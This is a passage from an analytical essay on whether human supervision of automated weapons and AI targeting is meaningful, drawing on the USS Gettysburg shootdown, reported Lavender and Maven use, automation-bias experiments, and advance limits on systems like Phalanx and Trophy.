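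An air defence crew watches for much longer, and the mistakes they need to catch are much rarer. If the software made one error in 10,000 flights, a crew who saw 50 friendly flights a day would see an error about every 200 days. By then they would have seen it classify thousands of aircraft correctly. That experience would make it reasonable for them to trust the software, though doing so would still be dangerous.

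Supervisors also lose skills they no longer use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but leaves them the unusual cases that demand the most skill. Officers learn to tell a returning jet from a missile by classifying hundreds of tracks by hand, but if software does the classifying, they mostly learn that it is usually right.

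The third difficulty is that supervisors depend on the machine to know what is happening. They see a symbol on a screen instead of the aircraft, and by the time the symbol is labelled "missile", the software has already turned uncertain measurements into an apparently definite object. Even someone with no automation bias can only check the symbol against another source, such as a second radar, a flight schedule or a voice on the radio. Without such a source, the supervisor's agreement with the machine adds no information about what the object is.

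### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile brought down a jet, whose two crew members ejected in time. The other narrowly missed. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

The Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating air defence for the carrier's strike group, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

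Equipment problems had been building up for weeks. Marine Corps Times (2025) describes regular outages of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, including one of about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded to the strikes earlier than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The strike group then reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who raised it with superiors.

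Several sources of information then failed at about the same time. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. A new shift was taking over in the combat information centre, where the crew run the ship's defences, and the people on duty did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning.

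That system had been failing in several ways, sometimes displaying old replies and sometimes not matching a reply to the track that the ships' shared radar network was following. An operator could therefore see no friendly reply beside a jet that was sending one. This is worse than having no IFF, because a crew who know the system is down can disregard a missing reply.

The watch team believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles. The ship fired at both between 11.25 and 11.26 pm UTC.

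The first jet's crew saw the launch and at first thought the missile was going after a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. The second crew saw the explosion, then another missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun it, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The strike group's lawyer noticed the mistake almost immediately, seeing friendly tracks at 11.25 where the system had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us." But Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. That was too late for the second jet, which came under fire within about a minute of the first.

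The investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised crew members for failing to voice concerns and for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) adds that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

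According to the investigators, the captain decided to fire, and the ship did not act by itself. The crew were therefore in the loop, but they approved the shots based on incorrect information from the ship's systems, so they had the same difficulty as a supervisor with a veto.

Several sources of information are supposed to protect against this. Suppose IFF, the data link and a second aircraft's radar each fail to identify a friendly jet one time in 20. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same jet only one time in 8,000. On the night of the shootdown, the equipment was degraded all at once, and the crew believed that two of its most important parts, IFF and Link 16, were working. The calculation doesn't apply in those conditions, and a crew that relies on it will be far too confident.

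The finding against the captain seems fair, since the investigation concluded that the information available on board contradicted the captain's decision. But it does not fully explain what happened. The investigators say that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited what the captain could do. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had built up from faulty equipment and poor preparation.

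### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence has gradually made human control less meaningful. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems from around the world and studied four sets of failures in detail: the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. All 764 people aboard the three airliners died.

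Bode and Watts argue that as machines take over more tasks, operators move from active control to passive supervision, and end up in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They have little to do most of the time, but then have to understand a complicated system and a confusing situation within seconds. Each new automated function may be a small change, but over several decades these changes greatly reduce the human role.

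They also make the more ambitious claim that this practice has created an unspoken norm. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and the debate about autonomous weapons generally treats these systems as unproblematic. As a result, they argue, armed forces have come to regard a reduced human role as appropriate without anyone having to defend it in public. If that is right, it creates a problem for Horowitz and Scharre. They base their account of meaningful control partly on what armed forces already do, and a definition taken from existing practice cannot show that the practice has deteriorated.

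The failure studies are good evidence of how supervision breaks down, but not of how often, because Bode and Watts selected cases in which someone shot down the wrong aircraft. When a crew correctly rejects a false alarm, there is rarely a public inquiry, so nobody outside the military can easily count the successes.

The claim about norms is also harder to establish than the claim about operators. Governments may accept automatic fire against missiles as a special case and still reject it for weapons that hunt people. But the response to past failures supports Bode and Watts. They note that specialists recognised the problems and armed forces changed some of their procedures, but none of this led to a fundamental rethink of whether to keep adding automation.

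They propose that international law should require anyone supervising such a weapon to have more than the ability to abort an attack. Operators should also understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's decisions instead of over-trusting it. The Gettysburg's watch team did not know that IFF was failing or when the jets were due back, so they could not have met this standard however long they had looked at the screen.

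### People make these mistakes too

One of Bode and Watts's own cases supports the objection that people also shoot at the wrong aircraft without much help from automation. The cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655, had an earlier version of the Gettysburg's Aegis combat system. The system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members supervising the system reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. A Navy inquiry attributed the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

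Seeing the target doesn't always prevent a mistake either. In 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them first, but mistook them for Iraqi ones.

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait within a short time. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested missiles fired from the ground. Reports soon pointed to a piloted aircraft instead, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter.

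A US official told the Wall Street Journal that one F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly beforehand. A day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, so Kuwaiti forces had good reason to be nervous.

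Ordinary procedure should have prevented the mistake. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air defence mission first challenges an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, goes to look at it. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, but the former pilot said that even if they were off, that would not justify firing at aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

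The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* finds it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range. This is good reason for caution about the reported explanation, though a single mistaken belief about who was in the area could have caused all three shots. The Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets and targeted a third for much the same reason.

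No official explanation has settled the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire without saying why it happened. The case is therefore weak evidence, but if the reports are correct, having a trained person in the cockpit did not prevent the losses.

In a later loss, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the pilot is in good condition and that a full investigation is under way. According to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, the Pentagon now intends to use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

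These cases show that removing automation would not remove the problem, but they don't show that machines make fewer mistakes than people. Comparing the number of Patriot errors with the number of pilots' errors would tell us very little unless we also knew how many aircraft each had classified and how difficult the conditions were. Armed forces rarely publish such figures.

The reply also does not rule out that a person and a machine together could do better than either alone. The Vincennes' software recorded the airliner's climb correctly when the crew did not. In 2003, people with a fuller picture of the airspace could have recognised a Tornado that the software had misread. To benefit from both, a crew needs a way to find out which one is wrong.

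### What a veto needs

A supervisor has to notice an alarm, check it and get an order to the weapon before the weapon fires, or at least before its missile arrives. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, enough for a short radio call if they had had a good connection and someone to ask. A 30-second call would use up almost all the time against a sea-skimming missile that arrives 32 seconds after crossing the horizon. A veto can therefore be useful in the first case and nearly worthless in the second, even with the same equipment and crew.

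Time helps only if the supervisor has independent information. In the earlier example of four false alarms and nine missiles, a well-informed supervisor might stop 90% of the shots at false alarms and wrongly stop 5% of the shots at missiles. That would save three or four friendly aircraft but leave a roughly 37% chance of letting at least one missile through. A supervisor with no independent information can only guess. Stopping half of all the shots at random would save two aircraft but let four or five missiles through, which could easily be worse than having no veto.

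An independent check can easily fail if it depends on a communication link, as it did when an Iranian missile unit shot down the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had not properly realigned its equipment after moving, so it misjudged the airliner's direction. The operator was supposed to get approval from the command centre, but could not get through and fired anyway.

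Equipment should therefore warn its users when it stops working. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that a fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. Officials told The War Zone that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Those repairs should give crews a more accurate picture, but crews also need a clear warning when part of it is missing.

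Finally, crews need practice, and ordinary service provides very little. A crew that would meet one misclassified aircraft every 200 days in service could meet several in an afternoon on a simulator. Some exercises would have to show the software reporting high confidence in a wrong classification, because crews learn to approve quickly when every alarm in a drill is real. The Navy says it has begun 15 training initiatives since the shootdown. Whether they make crews better at vetoing depends on how often crews have to hold fire during the training.

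Crews also need to practise disagreeing with each other. In its summary of the investigation in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people who should have challenged a bad decision did not do so firmly enough. It is difficult to challenge a captain who believes a missile is about to hit the ship, and someone who has never done it in an exercise is unlikely to do it in a real emergency.

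If a missile leaves no time for a check, the crew have to use their veto earlier. When friendly jets are due back, for example, they can take the weapon out of automatic mode or keep it from firing into the part of the sky where the jets will appear. Either choice gives up some protection against a real missile, so the crew need to know when the jets are coming. The Gettysburg's watch team did not know when the jets were due.

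## Do people check an AI system's targets when they have time to?

The crew of the Gettysburg had very little time to work out what they were shooting at. A staff planning an air strike usually has more, because commanders set the pace. Even so, officers who used a decision-support system in Gaza say they did almost no checking. Experiments also suggest that extra time doesn't help people who have nothing to check the machine's answer against, so haste is probably not the only reason people miss a machine's errors.

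### From data to a list of targets

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use software to produce targets. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence branch, first combines intercepted calls, satellite images, drone footage and social media posts in one database, known as "the pool". Software can then connect a phone number with a person, and the person with an address.

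Algorithms score the possible targets. For a site, the evidence may be a small change across years of satellite images, which could mean someone has buried a rocket launcher. For a person, it may be being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequent changes of phone and address. The scores produce a ranked list, and someone has to choose the score above which an entry becomes a proposed target.

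That threshold affects the accuracy of the list as well as its length. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 people who score above 80 are not militants, and 20% of the 17,000 who score between 60 and 80 are not militants. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 nearly doubles the list, but raises the number of people wrongly on it from 1,000 to 4,400.

The last step is human approval. Under the IDF's older procedure, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it before it entered the "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the new machine generated 100 a day, about 730 times the old rate. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, had argued in a book that AI would remove the "human bottleneck" in wartime, and the checking was part of that bottleneck.

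### Lavender

In April 2024, the news sites +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, the IDF program that scores people, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers and reposted as TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The officers said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of them said it had marked about 37,000 people. One, a senior officer whom the article calls B., said this was the peak and that the number depended on the rating threshold. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings because superiors kept demanding more.

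The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked out of 37,000. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample is also weak evidence of the error rate among people added later at a lower threshold. The error rate also depends on what counts as affiliation. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the program more likely to pick out civilians.

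The twenty-second review comes from B., who described spending about that long on each target, dozens of times a day, to confirm that the person was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check couldn't catch the error B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

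The IDF rejected these claims in a reply to the Guardian, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one.

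The Lavender investigation also describes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University that is hard to reconcile with the first part of this denial. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre explained how a program ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said it had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions.

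It is harder to settle whether analysts examined each target, since officers under pressure can skip an examination that a directive requires. The article in the NZ Herald has evidence for both sides. It says that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. But two people told the Post that the army had cut the required pieces of human-derived intelligence from two to one at the start of the war, and another said that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's investigation when they conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, but the article does not go that far.

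RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Most likely, review varied a great deal between units and from week to week, and sometimes came close to nothing when the target was a low-ranking man. The twenty-second review time is one officer's figure, and we shouldn't treat it as an average.

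The IDF also used software to estimate civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2024), a campaigning organisation, concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. One soldier described a crude method to the Post. To estimate the share of people remaining in a district, the unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the usual population. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

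The target centre appears to have had time for more careful checks. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed it around the clock. If a third of them had spent eight hours a day on vetting, they could have given each of 37,000 names a full hour in about 46 days. Membership of an armed group rarely changes in that time, so it can be checked without hurry. Whether the person is at home, and who else is there, can change within minutes and needs checking just before the strike. An officer who defended the practice to +972 said it wasn't worth investing manpower and time in a junior militant. That reason was a judgement about how much a mistake matters, rather than a time limit imposed by the enemy.

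### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify possible targets.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, DefenseScoop reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said then that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to the copy of Bloomberg's report in Jewish World Review. In April,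 Cooper told a Pentagon briefing that people were "always in the loop", as quoted in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These statements, as quoted, don't specify how long people spend reviewing each target, so a review could take two hours or ten seconds.

The news report *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a US Army corps had earlier used Maven to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. The army lost little by replacing the other 1,980 if they had mostly been searching for and copying information, but it lost a safeguard if some of them also noticed when a building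 had changed hands.

The most serious known case is the US strike on a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so AI's role remained unresolved. Even if Bloomberg and Petraeus are both right, we don't know what the person who made the decision saw, or how long they had to look at it.

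Campaigners make broader claims, some with weak support. Brian Hudson's commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. It cites a Reuters story from 20 March, less than three weeks into the campaign, which is doubtful support for that total. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target and warns that they may rely too heavily on the system. The warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence that they did. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That casts doubt on the claim that such tools make strikes safer, but it concerns a different war and older software.

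### Minutes per target

In the earlier example, four reviewers with 400 targets had six minutes for each. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, each proposal gets at most 4.8 minutes (10 × 8 × 60 / 1,000).

The typical target will get less than that. If 50 of the proposals are difficult and take an hour each, they use 3,000 minutes and leave 1.9 minutes for each of the other 950. Reviewers also need time to eat, hand over to the next shift and record their reasons.

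By the same calculation, reviewing 1,000 proposals properly, at half an hour each, would take 63 reviewers. At the Iran campaign's average of 430 targets a day, it would take 27, or somewhat more counting the proposals that reviewers reject. Suitable analysts may be scarce, but a command that can strike 430 targets a day could probably find a few dozen people to check them.

### What experiments have found

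*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft with some features hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

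Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help.

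In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the paper's model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

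This is some evidence that military education helps, though the groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups. The public had also taken part three years before the cadets, when people had less experience with AI.

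The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that distrust is a bigger problem than overtrust. That figure looks too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. That count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, where keeping a correct answer doesn't mean rejecting advice.

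Neither study isolates the effect of time, because the harder rounds combined tighter limits with more hidden features. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) set no time limit on decisions. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then came back without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. They said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

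In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, which had 423 participants, they reversed it in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Unlimited time didn't protect the participants because the symbol was no longer in the picture for them to check. An analyst with a photograph and a score is in much the same position, unless they have time to get another source and permission to use it. People who can check the evidence may well give way to the AI less often. Even in this study, participants who stuck to their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

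People seem to be warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of an ethical military decision, participants often wrote that a computer couldn't understand morality. None mentioned following its advice blindly, but people don't always notice or admit doing that. Approving a target also often depends on a factual question, such as who lives in a house, and people may think the machine has better information than they do.

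### From the laboratory to a headquarters

These experiments show that people can defer to bad advice, and they suggest who is more likely to do so. We can't infer from them how often trained targeting staff make this mistake. Professional analysts know their subject, can ask colleagues and may have to answer for an error. But they also work long shifts for weeks, often for commanders who want more targets.

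Holbrook's robot disagreed at random, whereas Lavender was reportedly right nine times out of ten. Lavender's users, like the Patriot crews, could easily learn to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

The participants were also free to disagree, whereas the officers who described Lavender said the army had essentially asked them to treat the system's output as an order. If that is true, the main problem was the instruction rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures can do harm by telling staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training analysts to be sceptical won't help much if their superiors don't want targets rejected.

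### Slowing approval down

A minimum review time would rule out approvals that take twenty seconds. At half an hour per target, ten reviewers could get through 160 a day. But a reviewer can let the time pass without checking anything, so the rule should also list what to check, for example a recent image, nearby schools and hospitals, and a second source that doesn't depend on the same phone. The IDF already had a two-source rule and reportedly relaxed it when the war began. Commanders bound by a rule like this shouldn't be able to relax it themselves, so perhaps someone outside the targeting staff should have to approve any change.

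A cap on proposals deals more directly with the cause. Headquarters would work out how many targets its reviewers can examine properly and set the software to propose no more than that. Staff would then have to put the most important targets first, and the junior fighters would probably drop off the list. Some lawful targets would escape attack, which could matter a great deal during an enemy offensive, so commanders would need a way to raise the cap in an emergency. Officers would also have to treat the cap as a maximum. B. described something closer to a quota to fill, with officers lowering the threshold whenever they ran short of people to attack.

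A second reviewer may add little safety if both reviewers work from the same file. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and 50 of those look sound in the file. If each reviewer catches 80% of the other 50, one reviewer misses 60 errors and two miss 52. A second reviewer with different information helps much more. Without extra staff, reviewing each target twice would cut the time per review from 4.8 minutes to 2.4.

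Another proposal is that people should form their own view before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation first, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own results suggest that answering first is not enough, because their participants always did so and then abandoned their answer in most cases when the robot disagreed. A stricter rule would send every disagreement to another person with access to other evidence, and would not let the reviewer settle it by switching to the machine's answer.

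Judging first is also difficult when the software chooses the files, because a reviewer who sees only proposed targets already knows the software's answer. A headquarters could mix in decoys, which are files on people and buildings that it knows are not targets, with the scores hidden, and remove any approved decoys before they reach a pilot. If one file in ten were a decoy, the time for each file would fall from 4.8 minutes to 4.3, but commanders would learn how often their reviewers approve a target that they should have rejected.

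## Can people exercise control before the weapon is switched on?

A headquarters can get more time by striking fewer targets, but a ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile. Instead, the crew can decide what a weapon may attack, in which directions and for how long before they switch it on, while they still have hours to think. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a paper from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that after deployment the weapon can use force without anyone's direct approval. The limits set beforehand apply during this period.

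Controls set before activation have to make up for the user not knowing exactly what the weapon will attack, where or when. Unlike someone firing a rifle, who picks the target, place and moment, the user of an autonomous weapon picks a description, and the weapon attacks whatever matches it. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) conclude that users need reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do in the place where they use it, and that they must exercise their own judgement over the use of force in each attack.

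The report sorts the measures into three kinds. Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, where and how long it can operate, and the damage it can do. They also include mechanisms that shut it down outside those bounds. Limits on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces out of the weapon's reach, such as through an exclusion zone at sea or a fence on land. Human–machine interaction covers supervision and the power to veto an attack or switch the weapon off. The text that states have discussed at the UN lists similar limits.

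Boulanin and colleagues expect almost every use to need all three types of control, with more of one type to make up for weakness in another. Landmines lack two of the three. Nobody can supervise a buried mine or call it off, so armies relied on warning signs and fences. These protected civilians so poorly that a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

Supervision has limits even with plenty of staff, and it takes many people. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A single armed drone would need three people, and ten would need 21. An armed force that buys autonomous weapons to save staff is unlikely to provide that many, so it will depend more on what people decide before the weapons are switched on.

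### A ship's gun

According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, Phalanx's search radar in automatic mode picks up an approaching missile at 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2. If all three distances are in nautical miles, a missile covering half a nautical mile per second would reach the ship 20 seconds after detection, 10 seconds after lock-on and 4 seconds after the first shot.

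The software fires only at a contact that is getting closer, is able to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) gives a stricter version of the second condition, in which the contact's predicted path must lead to the ship. A friendly jet that is flying past the ship but could still turn towards it meets the second condition only in the less strict version.

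None of these tests distinguishes a missile from an aircraft flying like one. Phalanx doesn't recognise the coded replies that friendly aircraft send, according to NavWeaps, so a friendly jet approaching at the wrong speed counts as a target. The crew can narrow the description, for example by raising the minimum speed to 150 m/s. That would exclude helicopters and jets on a slow landing approach, but it would also let through a propeller-driven attack drone.

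The direction of fire is easier to control. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a presentation by the manufacturer, lists programmable no-fire sectors among the requirements for a land-based defence system. The land version also uses rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, because the solid rounds that the Navy fires over water could kill people if they fell on land.

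The most important decision people make in advance is which mode to put the weapon in. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby. The captain said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. In manual, the radar should still sound an alarm, according to sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The captain had a good reason for using manual, but that setting can also keep the gun from firing at a real threat.

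On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. The gun locked on to the chaff and four rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt. NavWeaps calls this a malfunction and says it happened during a real missile attack. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, published by The War Zone, says it happened later that day, after the crew of another ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile. If so, there was probably no missile to shoot at.

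Sixteen months earlier, in an exercise off the US East Coast, USS El Paso's Phalanx had shot down a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. The second burst hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. A no-fire sector covering the neighbouring ship would have prevented both accidents. The sector would have had no drawback in the exercise, but in the Gulf it would have left a gap through which a missile could approach, and the crew would have had to keep adjusting the sector as the ships moved.

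### A tank's protection system

An active protection system defends a vehicle against rockets and missiles. Sensors detect the projectile, software classifies it by speed and trajectory, and a launcher fires something to destroy or deflect it. Israel's Trophy, fitted to Merkava tanks, is the best known. SIPRI found 17 such systems worldwide and reports that all are designed to run the whole sequence by themselves, because there is no time for a person to authorise a shot or even supervise it.

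A grenade can cover 100 m in 0.4 seconds, and a person's reaction alone would take more than half of that time. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system needing 0.3 seconds to react could stop a typical anti-tank missile only from 400 m or more. This seems pessimistic, since a missile travelling at 300 m/s covers only 90 m in that time, but the estimate may allow for other delays or a faster missile. Waiting for someone to press a button would add another 60 to 75 m to the minimum distance. The fastest system SIPRI mentions reacts in under a thousandth of a second.

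The main danger is to people beside the vehicle. Many of these systems fire explosive rounds. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the US military had not yet fielded one and was worried about the threat to civilians and its own troops. Nobody can check for bystanders in 0.4 seconds, so any protection for nearby soldiers has to be in place beforehand. Defining the threat narrowly helps, because a system that reacts only to fast projectiles heading for the vehicle will fire less often. Soldiers can also keep clear of the launchers.

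When soldiers can't keep clear, the crew can switch the system off. That leaves the vehicle exposed at a bad moment, since soldiers often climb out where an ambush is likely. An early Russian system, Drozd, covered only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret. This was a serious weakness, but soldiers knew which side to avoid.

Trophy's use in Gaza in 2014 reportedly caused no civilian casualties. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it comes from one short conflict and doesn't cover injuries to soldiers. SIPRI notes that little is known about the rules crews follow. On a vehicle with nobody aboard, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator, which a designer can accept more easily because there is no crew to protect.

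### A drone that loses its link

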